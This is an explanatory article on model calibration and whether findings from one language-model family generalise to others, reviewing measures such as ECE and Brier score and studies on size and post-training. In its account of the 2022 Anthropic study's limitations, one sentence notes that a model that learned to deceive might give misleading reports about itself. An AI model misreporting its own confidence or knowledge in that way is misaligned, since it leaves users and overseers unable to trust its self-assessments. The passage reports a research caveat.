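# Do calibration findings from one AI model family hold for future models?

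## Calibration, model families and what "generalises" can mean

Calibration is the match between a language model's confidence in its answers and how often those answers are right. A model that makes many mistakes can still be useful if its confidence drops when it errs, because the user then knows which answers to check. Researchers have made many claims about how calibration changes with a model's size or training, and a good number of them were first based on a single developer's models.

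In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four models from the AI company Anthropic, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, and the usual measure of a model's size). On BIG Bench, a large public collection of tasks, calibration improved with size in almost all cases. Four models from one training setup can't settle whether Anthropic's next model will be better calibrated again, or whether another company's large model will be better calibrated than its small one. The answers depend on how the study measured calibration and how much the new model has in common with the old ones. They also depend on what "generalises" means, since people use the word in at least four different ways.

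### Measuring calibration

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gives every answer a confidence of 80%. If eight answers are right, the model is calibrated on those questions. If five are right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points, and if all ten are right, it is underconfident by 20. Perfect calibration requires confidence to match accuracy at every level of confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) defines this as Pr(Z = 1 | C) = C, where C is the confidence and Z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

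Only a set of answers can be calibrated or miscalibrated, so calibration is a property of a model together with a set of questions. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) call this dependence on the questions crucial in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. A model may be calibrated on trivia but badly overconfident on arithmetic, so even the claim "this model is well calibrated" extends a result beyond the questions tested.

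Most studies compress calibration into one number. For the expected calibration error (ECE), the evaluator sorts the answers into groups, or bins, by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here N is the number of answers, n_b the number in bin b, acc_b the share of those that are right, and conf_b their average confidence. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence c in each answer and the outcome z, again 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

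Brier = (1 / N) × Σ (c_i − z_i)²

For example, a model might answer ten questions, five with a confidence of 0.9 and five with 0.6, and get four of the first group and two of the second right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, each with half the weight, so the ECE is 0.15. For the Brier score, the four right answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each and the wrong one 0.81. The two right answers at 0.6 contribute 0.16 each and the three wrong ones 0.36 each. The total is 2.25, which divided by ten answers gives a score of 0.225. Lower is better on both measures.

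If the same model instead gave all ten answers a confidence of 0.6, its ECE would fall to zero because six of the ten are right, but the confidence would no longer help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* gives this as the standard warning about ECE. The Brier score does reflect the loss, rising to 0.24. Anyone who knew only the model's overall accuracy could get that score, which makes it a useful baseline. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) recommends reporting the improvement over this baseline, which is only 6% for the mixed confidences above. Discrimination is the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. AUROC is 0.71 for the mixed confidences and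 0.5, the same as chance, for the constant ones.

Papers that report the same measure may compute it differently. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of answers in each, while *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) uses fifteen bins of equal width. It also sums the squared errors over all the answer options, so its Brier score runs from 0 to 2. A blind guess among four options, with 25% confidence in each, scores 0.75 on this version and 0.1875 on the version that considers only whether the chosen answer is right. The raw figures from two such papers are therefore not comparable. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that ECE can also fall merely because accuracy rises towards an unchanged level of confidence.

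### Where the confidence comes from

The formulas take a confidence as given, and researchers have several ways of getting one.

Token-probability confidence comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to its output tokens, which are words and word fragments. For a multiple-choice question, the evaluator reads the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D at the point where the answer belongs, rescales them to add up to one, and takes the highest as the model's confidence. Free-form answers of several tokens are harder, because the evaluator has to average the token probabilities in some way and the same answer can be worded in many ways, which splits its probability. Companies that sell access to their models often withhold these probabilities.

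P(True) avoids the problem of wording. The model generates an answer, then the evaluator shows it that answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability the model assigns to "True". Kadavath and colleagues used this method to extend their multiple-choice results to open questions.

Verbalised confidence is the confidence a model states when asked, for instance "73%". *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare fifteen commercial models because it works with any model that can follow the request. The stated numbers can fail to make sense as probabilities. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) found models stating less than 25% for their preferred answer out of four. If the model hedges in words, someone has to decide what number a word like "probably" stands for, and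 annotators working in seven languages gave such words noticeably different values.

An evaluator can measure a model's confidence by asking it the same question repeatedly and checking how often the answers agree. If seven out of ten answers agree, the confidence is 70%. This method takes extra computation, but it doesn't require access to the model's internals or require the model to state its confidence as a number. For open questions, Nakkiran and colleagues first had another language model reduce each reply to its gist, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer.

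These four methods measure different quantities, and even one method can give very different readings. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it when they read its token probabilities. They tested five models on four sets of questions, making twenty settings in all. After a bare question, the average token confidence was 0.149, and the model looked underconfident in 18 settings. After the prompt that had originally produced the answers, the average was 0.732, and the model looked overconfident in all 20. A claim such as "larger models are better calibrated" therefore needs to specify the measure of confidence, and a replication that switches from token probabilities to stated percentages tests a different claim.

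### Families, release lines and stages of training

How widely a finding might generalise also depends on what the tested models share. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) defines a training recipe as everything a developer controls in training, including architecture, data and random seeds, and a family as models that share central parts of a recipe. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) defines a family more loosely, as models from one provider that typically share a pre-training method but differ in size or later tuning. In what follows, a model family means models from one developer that have largely the same recipe and differ mainly in size.

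Models in the same family can differ in more than size. Meta's Llama-2 comes close to varying only in size, because its versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters were trained on the same text with the same protocol. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025) uses it for that reason. In the three families for which *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) added larger models, the architecture and numerical precision changed along with the parameter count, so a difference between two sizes may not be caused by size. Models can also be too closely related. Three Llama models in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) derive from a common parent, so the differences between them probably understate what separate training runs would produce. Closely related models also provide partly overlapping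 evidence, so their effective sample size, the number of independent models that would be equally informative, is smaller than the number of models tested.

A release line, by contrast, is the series of generations that one developer issues under the same name, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3.1. Between generations, the developer can change the data, the architecture and every later stage of development. The "next model" in the opening example is normally a new generation in the release line, and only rarely another size in the family that the researchers tested. A new generation can behave differently from another size in the same family. Within each generation that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested, the larger model had the better Brier score, yet Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models and far worse than a blind guesser whose stated confidence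 matches its chance of being right. This compares a small new model with larger old ones, so it does not isolate the effect of a new generation, but it does show that a newer model can score worse than an older one.

The stage of training also matters. A base model is trained only to predict text. Most people use post-trained models, which are trained further to follow instructions or to please human raters. Kadavath and colleagues worked almost entirely with base models. Their few post-trained models looked miscalibrated, but a single adjustment that flattened all the probabilities corrected most of this on several tests. Terranova and colleagues compared 23 base and post-trained models from five families and found that instruction tuning generally worsened calibration when they read confidence from token probabilities or repeated answers, but improved it when the model stated its confidence.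 Applying Kadavath and colleagues' 2022 result to a present-day chatbot therefore means changing the stage of training as well as the model, and quite possibly the measure of confidence too.

### Four claims in one word

An invented example helps to separate the meanings of "generalises". A developer trains models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters and tests them on a fixed set of questions, using token probabilities as the measure of confidence. Their expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04, respectively.

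The most modest claim is that the effect exists, meaning that larger models were better calibrated in at least one family. Three careful measurements can establish this, and results from later models can't refute it. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, borrows the terms "idiographic" for the description of a single case and "nomothetic" for the search for general laws. Ordinary wording blurs this distinction. When ffrench-Constant and colleagues credit early work with showing that "models can express calibrated confidence when prompted appropriately", the word "can" keeps the statement close to an existence claim. Without "can", the statement would apply to all models.

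"Generalises" may instead mean that the effect holds at other sizes in the same family. A 30-billion-parameter model in that family should then have an ECE between 0.08 and 0.04, which is a fairly safe prediction if the recipe is the same. Extrapolating beyond the largest tested model is riskier. In the invented series, ECE falls by 0.04 with every tenfold increase in size, so the straight line reaches zero at a trillion parameters and then turns negative, which is impossible for an ECE. The trend has to bend somewhere, and the three small models are not enough to show where. König and colleagues argue more generally that experiments on small models cannot by themselves show that a result will hold at a larger scale.

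A claim about direction in other families leaves the size of the effect open. If calibration error in a rival's models falls from 0.30 to 0.28 as they grow, the direction holds, but the improvement is too small to be of much use. The claim fails for a third company's models if their error rises from 0.10 to 0.15. Such reversals occur with other behaviours. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* examines how models give up an answer when a user pushes back, and reports that the kinds of pushback that worked best shifted in opposite directions in the Qwen and Llama families. It should also be clear whether a claim about direction covers every family, most families or only the average, since the average can improve while a sizeable minority gets worse.

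The most demanding claim is that one can predict the size of the effect for an unreleased model, for example that a rival's next 100-billion-parameter model will have an ECE between 0.02 and 0.07. Such a forecast depends on the between-family variance, which measures how much the effect differs from one family to another. Suppose that ECE falls by 0.03 on average for each tenfold increase in size, but by anywhere from 0 to 0.06 in individual families. Researchers would then need to report a prediction interval, a range expected to contain the effect in one new family. Because families differ so much, this interval would stay wide even if the average were known almost exactly.

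Each of these claims needs its own evidence. A trend can hold across all the sizes of one family and be absent from every other family, or it can appear in most families and still break down at sizes nobody has tested. A new generation in a release line doesn't fit neatly under any of the claims. It has a new recipe, as a rival's model does, but it probably inherits data, methods and staff from its predecessor. A finding may therefore carry over to it more often than to an unrelated model, though how much more often has to be measured.

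Each kind of claim needs different evidence. One sound study is enough to show that an effect exists. A claim about other sizes needs more models from the same recipe, including some larger than those that suggested the trend. Support for a claim about an effect's direction depends more on the number of families tested than on the number of models. Prediction requires enough families to estimate how much they differ, and then a check against models not used in the estimate. König and colleagues note that pooling more families makes the average more precise, but the average may describe none of them well.

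## What studies of one model family have found

Much of what people now say about calibration comes from three studies, from 2017, 2022 and 2023. Each got at least one of its main results by comparing models that differed in little besides their size or stage of training. The 2017 study found that larger networks were worse calibrated, while the 2022 study found that larger models were better calibrated, so the two trends cannot both hold for neural networks in general.

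### Model size

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana reported that neural networks typically give well-calibrated probabilities when they choose between two categories. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found that this no longer held for the networks then in use. They trained networks to sort images or documents into categories, and used the probability each network gave its chosen category as its confidence. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, LeNet, a five-layer network designed in 1998, had an ECE of 0.049. A 110-layer ResNet, a design from 2016, was more accurate but had an ECE of 0.165, because its confidence was far higher than its accuracy.

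LeNet and ResNet differ in many ways besides size, so Guo and colleagues also varied one property at a time. They kept a ResNet's width at 64 filters per layer and changed its depth, then kept the depth at 14 layers and changed the width. ECE grew substantially with both depth and width, and even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated. Calibration also got worse when they added batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, to a six-layer network. The same happened when they trained the 110-layer ResNet with less weight decay, a penalty that discourages large parameter values.

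They suggested that size has this effect because a large network can keep reducing its training loss (the quantity that training minimises) even after it classifies almost every training image correctly, by becoming more confident. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the test loss got worse, which means the network was assigning worse probabilities even as it chose the right category more often.

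The paper gives much stronger evidence for widespread miscalibration than for a trend with model size. Miscalibration turned up in several kinds of network, including recurrent networks for text, with ECE typically between 0.04 and 0.10. The size trend comes from ResNets on CIFAR-100 alone. Even the difference between old and new designs depends heavily on the task. The ResNet's ECE was 0.117 higher than LeNet's on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, it was only 0.016 higher (0.046 against 0.030). Guo and colleagues wrote that they "cannot claim causality", but the broader wording began in their own conclusion, which says they had demonstrated "strong effects" of model capacity, normalisation and regularisation on calibration.

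Later authors broadened the 2017 paper's finding further. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) credits that paper with showing that modern deep networks, "including transformers", can become overconfident. Transformers are the architecture behind today's language models, but the 2017 experiments included none. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) tested two, BERT and RoBERTa, and found them calibrated without any correction on data like that used to tune them. A 2021 survey of image classifiers found that the newest designs no longer fitted the older pattern.

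The opposite trend comes from Anthropic's language models. The four models that Kadavath and colleagues tested, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, shared one architecture and one training setup, and each had processed 850 billion tokens of text. They left out smaller models, which did badly on many of the tests. The multiple-choice questions came from BIG Bench and from four other sets:

- MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects
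- TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions
- QuALITY, on understanding long passages
- LogiQA, on logical reasoning

The measure of confidence was the token probability of the option letters.

Calibration on BIG Bench improved with model size and also depended on how the researchers posed the questions. It improved when they put five solved examples before each question, and it was worse in BIG Bench's default format, where the model has to write out the whole answer. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration, since even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely. Accuracy also improved with size, but Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the BIG Bench tasks.

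The body of the paper attributes good calibration to "our largest models". The abstract broadens this to "larger models" but keeps the condition that the questions have the right format. Four years later, Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026) cite the study in *The Confidence Trap* when they write that large language models "are stated to be rather well-calibrated", without mentioning size, format or developer. They add, citing another source, that larger or fine-tuned models are not always better calibrated.

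One study tested six openly available models with 6 to 9 billion parameters on sentences that ended in "him" or "her". A prediction counted as right if it matched the annotators' judgement of which version was more biased. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.076 for GPT-J-6B to 0.327 for Gemma-2-9B. This is an unusual definition of a right answer, so the high figure doesn't contradict the 2022 results on factual questions. But the range shows that "language models are well calibrated" is unsafe as a general statement, even for models of about the same size.

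### Asking models what they know

Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether a model could judge answers it had produced itself, rather than options supplied by a multiple-choice question. They used P(True) on five kinds of task: trivia, completing a passage, arithmetic, mathematical word problems and writing computer code. When the prompt contained no solved examples, the probabilities were poorly calibrated and clustered near 50%. Including twenty examples improved calibration considerably. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped, though less on word problems and code, where answers are long.

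Performance on these judgements improved with model size in almost all cases. The researchers also compared accuracy on all answers with accuracy on only the answers given a P(True) above 50%. The selected answers were right more often, and the difference grew with model size. This result partly reflects discrimination, which can be good even when all of a model's probabilities are too high.

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it proposes any answer. Making this estimate requires extra training. For each trivia question, the researchers drew 30 answers from the model and checked them. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the question entered the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They added a small output layer to the model and trained the whole network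 to predict these labels.

On new trivia questions, the resulting probabilities were well calibrated, especially in the larger models. On other tasks, calibration was often poor. It was worst on Lambada, the passage-completion task, where the 52-billion-parameter model gave low probabilities to nearly everything. Its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 that a constant answer of 50% would score. After the researchers included Lambada and two other tasks in the training, the score fell to 0.108. The good calibration on trivia therefore depended on the model, the added training and the type of question.

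The probabilities did change sensibly with new information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model's P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when the researchers put the encyclopaedia article on the Idaho hall of fame before the question, although the training had included no such articles.

In one experiment, Kadavath and colleagues departed from the fixed recipe by comparing two 12-billion-parameter models with identical architecture but different training text. Model A was trained on four passes through a high-quality collection, and Model B on one pass mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. If P(IK) measured only how hard a question is, both models should give similar values to the same questions. The researchers looked at trivia questions that only one of the two models answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the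 questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. Model B averaged 0.477 on the questions only it got right and 0.409 on those only A got right. These differences of roughly six percentage points suggest that P(IK) carries some information about the particular model, though not much.

This experiment answered its intended question, but it could not show whether calibration would still improve with size on different training text, because both models were the same size. To test that, the researchers would have needed to train a second series of small and large models on the other mixture.

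The researchers' list of limitations doesn't mention other model families. They expected models trained on human feedback to be less well calibrated than their base models. Because language models are trained to imitate human writing, the analysis could not distinguish the truth from what people say. A model that learned to deceive might also give misleading reports about itself. Finally, they had studied only five datasets of open questions, and described their observations about trends and generalisation as "limited in power and scope". This last caveat comes closest to the question of other families.

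### Before and after post-training

A single family also lets a developer compare the same model at two stages of training. The usual form of post-training in 2022 was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. To correct the miscalibration of Anthropic's RLHF models, Kadavath and colleagues used temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues had found surprisingly effective on image classifiers. If z_k is the model's raw score for option k, the corrected probability is

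p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all the options. At T = 1, nothing changes. A larger T flattens the probabilities, but leaves their order, and so the model's choice, as it was. With two options and T = 2.5, a confidence of 95% becomes about 76%. For the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a suitable temperature reduced ECE from 0.165 to 0.013. For Anthropic's post-trained models, T = 2.5 largely corrected calibration on three different tests. The information needed for good calibration had survived the training, at least on those tests, but Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that no temperature could repair.

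The best-known measurement of this kind is in OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which tested GPT-4 on the same subset of MMLU questions before and after post-training. The model's ECE rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after post-training with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

The GPT-4 comparison is unusually direct because both versions come from the same pre-training run and answered the same questions. But it covers only one model, one set of multiple-choice questions and the probabilities of answer options. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, cite it for the broader claim that "instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration", which covers more than one training method and isn't limited to GPT-4. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) likewise says that pre-trained models are typically well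 calibrated but become poorly calibrated once developers adapt them to human preferences.

These statements may well be right for many models. The GPT-4 figures can't establish them or show which part of post-training worsened calibration, because OpenAI reported figures only for the base model and the final model. Nakkiran and colleagues have since examined the steps in between by comparing three versions of Mistral-7B, an open model from the French company Mistral. One was the base model. Another had gone through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. The third had gone through supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the answers that people or other models preferred. Only the DPO model was significantly miscalibrated.

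*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes a similar contrast in Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba, which had already gone through reinforcement learning. Further supervised fine-tuning reduced their average ECE to 0.034. Further reinforcement learning left it at 0.135, slightly lower than before, but only because accuracy had moved closer to the models' overly high confidence. Some kinds of post-training therefore appear to do little harm to calibration, and one kind can undo the harm from another, so "post-training hurts calibration" is too coarse a summary. It also doesn't fit stated confidence, as the results of Terranova and colleagues showed.

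### The case for studying a single family

For questions about causes, it would be a mistake to dismiss studies of a single model family in favor of large surveys, even though people have generalized too far from the single-family results.

Among the six models that Sabir and colleagues compared, Gemma-2-9B had over four times the ECE of GPT-J-6B. But the two models differ in developer, architecture, training text, age and much else, so nobody can tell from this comparison which difference was responsible. When Kadavath and colleagues found that the 52-billion-parameter model was better calibrated than the 800-million-parameter one, they could rule out differences in architecture, training text and amount of text. The GPT-4 comparison is even more controlled, since the post-trained model began as an exact copy of the pre-trained one.

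A comparison of successive releases from one developer has much less of this control. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 on practice material for the US medical licensing examination. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with only 55% for GPT-3.5 answers with a similar probability. The paper suggests from this that the calibration of language models may increase with scale. But the improvement can't be credited to scale, because OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size and a new generation may differ from the last in much more than size.

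Developers' studies of their own models are also valuable because developers can test versions that outsiders can't. An outside researcher can repeat the Mistral comparison because all three versions are public. OpenAI never released the pre-trained GPT-4 to the public, so OpenAI was in the best position to measure it. Developers now rarely publish such measurements. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent models or model series, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. If developers stop publishing before-and-after comparisons for closed models, a survey of released models can't replace them, however large it is.

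One family can also be enough to refute a universal claim. One carefully measured ResNet with an ECE of 0.165 shows that neural networks are not always well calibrated. The GPT-4 result shows that post-training does not always leave calibration intact, and Anthropic's experiment with T = 2.5 shows that the damage is not always beyond repair. The usual mistake is to read "not always" as "never". The ResNet showed only that modern networks can be badly calibrated, so Desai and Durrett did not contradict that result when they later found well-calibrated transformers.

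### What stays fixed

The control that makes a single-family study good at isolating causes also limits it. If the researchers never vary part of the recipe, they can't find out whether their result depends on it. A simple formula makes this precise. Let s be the logarithm (to base 10) of the number of parameters, so that s rises by 1 when a model becomes ten times larger, and let r stand for some feature of the recipe, for example 0 if the developer goes through the training text once and 1 if it goes through it many times. Suppose that over some range of sizes

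ECE = a + b·s + c·r + d·s·r

The term c·r means that the recipe shifts calibration equally at every size. The interaction term d·s·r means that the recipe also changes the effect of size. Collecting the terms in s gives a slope of b + d·r, which is the change in ECE for every tenfold increase in size.

With invented values of b = −0.04 and d = 0.06, ECE falls by 0.04 with each tenfold increase in size in a family with r = 0, and rises by 0.02 in a family with r = 1. A developer that always uses the r = 0 recipe will correctly measure that recipe's slope as −0.04, and testing forty sizes instead of four will only make the estimate more precise. The developer can't estimate d from these data, so it can't tell whether a rival's models will show the same trend, a weaker one or the reverse.

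If such interactions were large, one would expect opposite trends like those in ResNets and Anthropic's models. The comparison is loose because the two studies differ in nearly everything. The ResNets classified images and had learned almost all of their training examples, while Anthropic's models answered written questions and were trained on 850 billion tokens. Any of these differences could have reversed the trend, and neither study varied them together with size. The trend that Kadavath and colleagues found does not hold even for all language models that only predict text. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the calibration of base models did not depend significantly on size, and that models with a billion parameters or fewer were already remarkably well calibrated. They measured confidence by grouping repeated answers by meaning, so either this measure or the way the models were trained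 could explain the difference.

Anthropic trained all four of its models on the same 850 billion tokens, so the larger models had far less text per parameter. The smallest had about 1,060 tokens per parameter and the largest had 16. If the improvement in calibration came partly from that ratio, a developer that gives its larger models proportionally more text might see a different trend. Size and the ratio changed together across the four models, so their effects can't be separated using these results.

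A developer could investigate one such dependence by training just four models, a small and a large one under each of two recipes, and comparing the two slopes. In the invented example, the slopes would be −0.04 and 0.02, and d is the difference between them. Training four sizes under one recipe would take at least as many training runs and give no estimate of d. But the experiment tests only the feature that the developer thought to change, and a future model's recipe may differ in ways that nobody has listed.

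## What surveys of many model families have found

### Image classifiers after 2017

Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that calibration got worse as image classifiers grew. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues tested whether this trend had continued in the bigger and more accurate classifiers of later years, using 180 models from 16 families. The models classified photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, and from 78 altered or newly collected sets of images.

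Two of the newest designs, the Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, were among the best calibrated. ViT applies the transformer architecture to patches of an image, and MLP-Mixer uses an even simpler kind of layer. Neither relies on convolutions, the small sliding filters used in ResNets and most earlier image networks. Both were more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017, so the expected decline in calibration did not happen.

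The trend with size held in most families, where larger models had a slightly higher ECE on ordinary ImageNet photographs. It was clearest after the researchers used temperature scaling to correct each model's general over- or underconfidence. In one family, ResNeXt-WSL, which learned from the hashtags on billions of social media images, the larger models were both more accurate and better calibrated.

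The trend reversed under distribution shift, when the test data differed from the training data. One benchmark contained ImageNet photographs damaged in 15 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of severity. Calibration generally got worse as the damage increased, but more slowly in larger models, so in most families the larger models were better calibrated on badly damaged images. Tests of the same networks on only clean photographs would therefore have shown the opposite effect of size from tests on only damaged ones.

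Minderer and colleagues then asked why some families were better calibrated than others. In BiT, a family of ResNets with 26 million to 937 million parameters, larger models were more accurate but worse calibrated. At any given accuracy, ViT models were better calibrated than BiT models, so size couldn't be the whole reason.

The amount of training data didn't explain the difference either. The researchers compared BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. More data made the models more accurate but had no consistent effect on their calibration after temperature scaling. From the smallest dataset to the largest, the ECE was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 for a small model, and 0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236 for a larger one. Longer training on the same data improved accuracy and slightly worsened calibration, much as increasing model size did.

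That left architecture as the most likely explanation. The evidence for it is weaker than the evidence against size and data, because the researchers reached it by elimination and did not train pairs of models that differed only in architecture. They wrote that further work was needed to show whether the advantage of non-convolutional designs generalises.

They also found that, among BiT models, higher accuracy went with either higher or lower ECE, depending on how many bins they used. With more bins, each bin holds fewer answers, so chance differences between confidence and accuracy inflate the ECE more. This inflation is largest when accuracy is near 50%, so using many bins favours accurate models. In a bin of 100 answers, measured accuracy typically differs from its true value by about 5 percentage points if the true value is 50%, but by only 3 points if it is 90%.

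### Size in language models

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, surveyed 80 language models with 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters. All of them answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. A single prompt asked for a short explanation, an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and, if the model was unsure, hedging words such as "probably". The researchers drew three measures of confidence from each reply:

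- the stated number
- the average token probability over the whole reply, including the explanation
- a score from another language model for how certain the wording sounded

The token probabilities here are not comparable with those of Kadavath and colleagues, who looked only at the letters of the answer options.

Tao and colleagues compared Alibaba's Qwen3 models to isolate the effect of size. From 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, ECE fell at every step for stated numbers (0.663 to 0.228), token probabilities (0.579 to 0.149) and wording (0.356 to 0.218).

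Their full results also cover other families. For stated numbers, ECE fell from 0.361 to 0.282 to 0.165 across Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. In Google's Gemma 3, it fell from 0.782 at 1 billion parameters to 0.234 at 27 billion, without rising at any size in between. The effect therefore has the same direction in families from at least three developers. Accuracy also rose at each of these steps, which may explain part of the improvement.

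The trend was less regular when the Qwen3 models ran in thinking mode, in which they write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The ECE of stated numbers fell from 0.556 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.073 at 8 billion, but was higher at 14 billion (0.096) and 32 billion (0.099). Accuracy was almost the same at 8, 14 and 32 billion. ECE was lower than at 8 billion in the 30-billion model (0.068) and the largest, 235-billion model (0.025). Unlike the rest of the series, these two models use only some of their parameters for each input, so size is not the only difference.

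Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, found lower calibration error in larger models on a very different test. They took facts such as where a person died, wrote one statement for each possible answer, and compared the probabilities that 29 models gave to the statements. In the older OPT family from Meta, calibration error fell from 0.299 at 125 million parameters to 0.154 at 6.7 billion, and in Qwen3.5 it fell from 0.247 at 0.8 billion to 0.114 at 9 billion. (They used a version of ECE with equal numbers of answers in each bin.)

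One of Kissling and colleagues' ways of estimating confidence is an exception to the trend, although they write that the trend applies to all of them. This estimate came from how widely a model's answers varied over five rewordings of the same statement. Under this measure, calibration error rose with size in every series of text-generating models for which they report it, for example from 0.288 to 0.433 across three Llama models. They considered this a poor estimate of confidence, but the result shows that the choice of measure can reverse the effect of size in several families at once.

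A close look at a single family gives an even less orderly picture. For *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*, researchers fine-tuned the three Llama-2 models on two tasks. In the inference task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the paraphrase task, it decides whether two questions mean the same thing. The researchers used the probability of the chosen category as the confidence, and got these results:

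| Model | Inference: accuracy | Inference: average confidence | Inference: ECE | Paraphrase: accuracy | Paraphrase: average confidence | Paraphrase: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 85.5% | 84.9% | 0.013 | 89.0% | 90.4% | 0.014 |
| 13 billion | 88.3% | 83.2% | 0.055 | 89.1% | 90.7% | 0.017 |
| 70 billion | 91.1% | 80.2% | 0.110 | 92.3% | 92.1% | 0.005 |

On the inference task, the larger models were right more often but less confident, so the largest was badly underconfident and had the worst ECE. The same model had the best ECE on the paraphrase task. It also had the best Brier score on both tasks, because that score reflects accuracy and discrimination as well as calibration.

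When asked to state their confidence, the two smaller models gave about 99% on average on both tasks, well above their accuracy. The 70-billion-parameter model gave 90% on inference and 94% on paraphrases, both within two points of its accuracy. On the inference task, the smallest model therefore looks like the best calibrated of the three when judged by its internal probabilities, but the worst when judged by its stated confidence.

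The same researchers repeated the comparison on BERT and on Vision Transformers. Smaller BERT models mostly had a lower ECE but a worse Brier score. The largest Vision Transformer was the worst calibrated, but the smallest was much worse than the middle one, so calibration didn't consistently improve or worsen with size.

*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) found that larger models such as GPT-4o were better calibrated overall than smaller ones, but that distractors (tempting wrong answers) misled them more.

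### Hard and easy questions

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from five developers on six sets of questions. They preregistered the study, committing to a plan of analysis in advance. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) also reports systematic overconfidence in GPT and Llama models.

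Models were underconfident on some tests and overconfident on others, which the average does not show. On reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, ten of the 11 models were underconfident. OpenAI's o3, for example, was right 98% of the time with an average confidence of 76%. On logic questions from the LSAT, the law school entrance test, Llama 3.1 70B was right 38% of the time with an average confidence of 90%.

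A test that is hard for one model can be easy for another. On the same LSAT questions, o3 was right 97% of the time and underconfident by 15 points, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 was right 42% of the time and overconfident by 39 points. Only 86 LSAT questions remained after the researchers dropped those that at least one model failed to answer in a usable form, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance.

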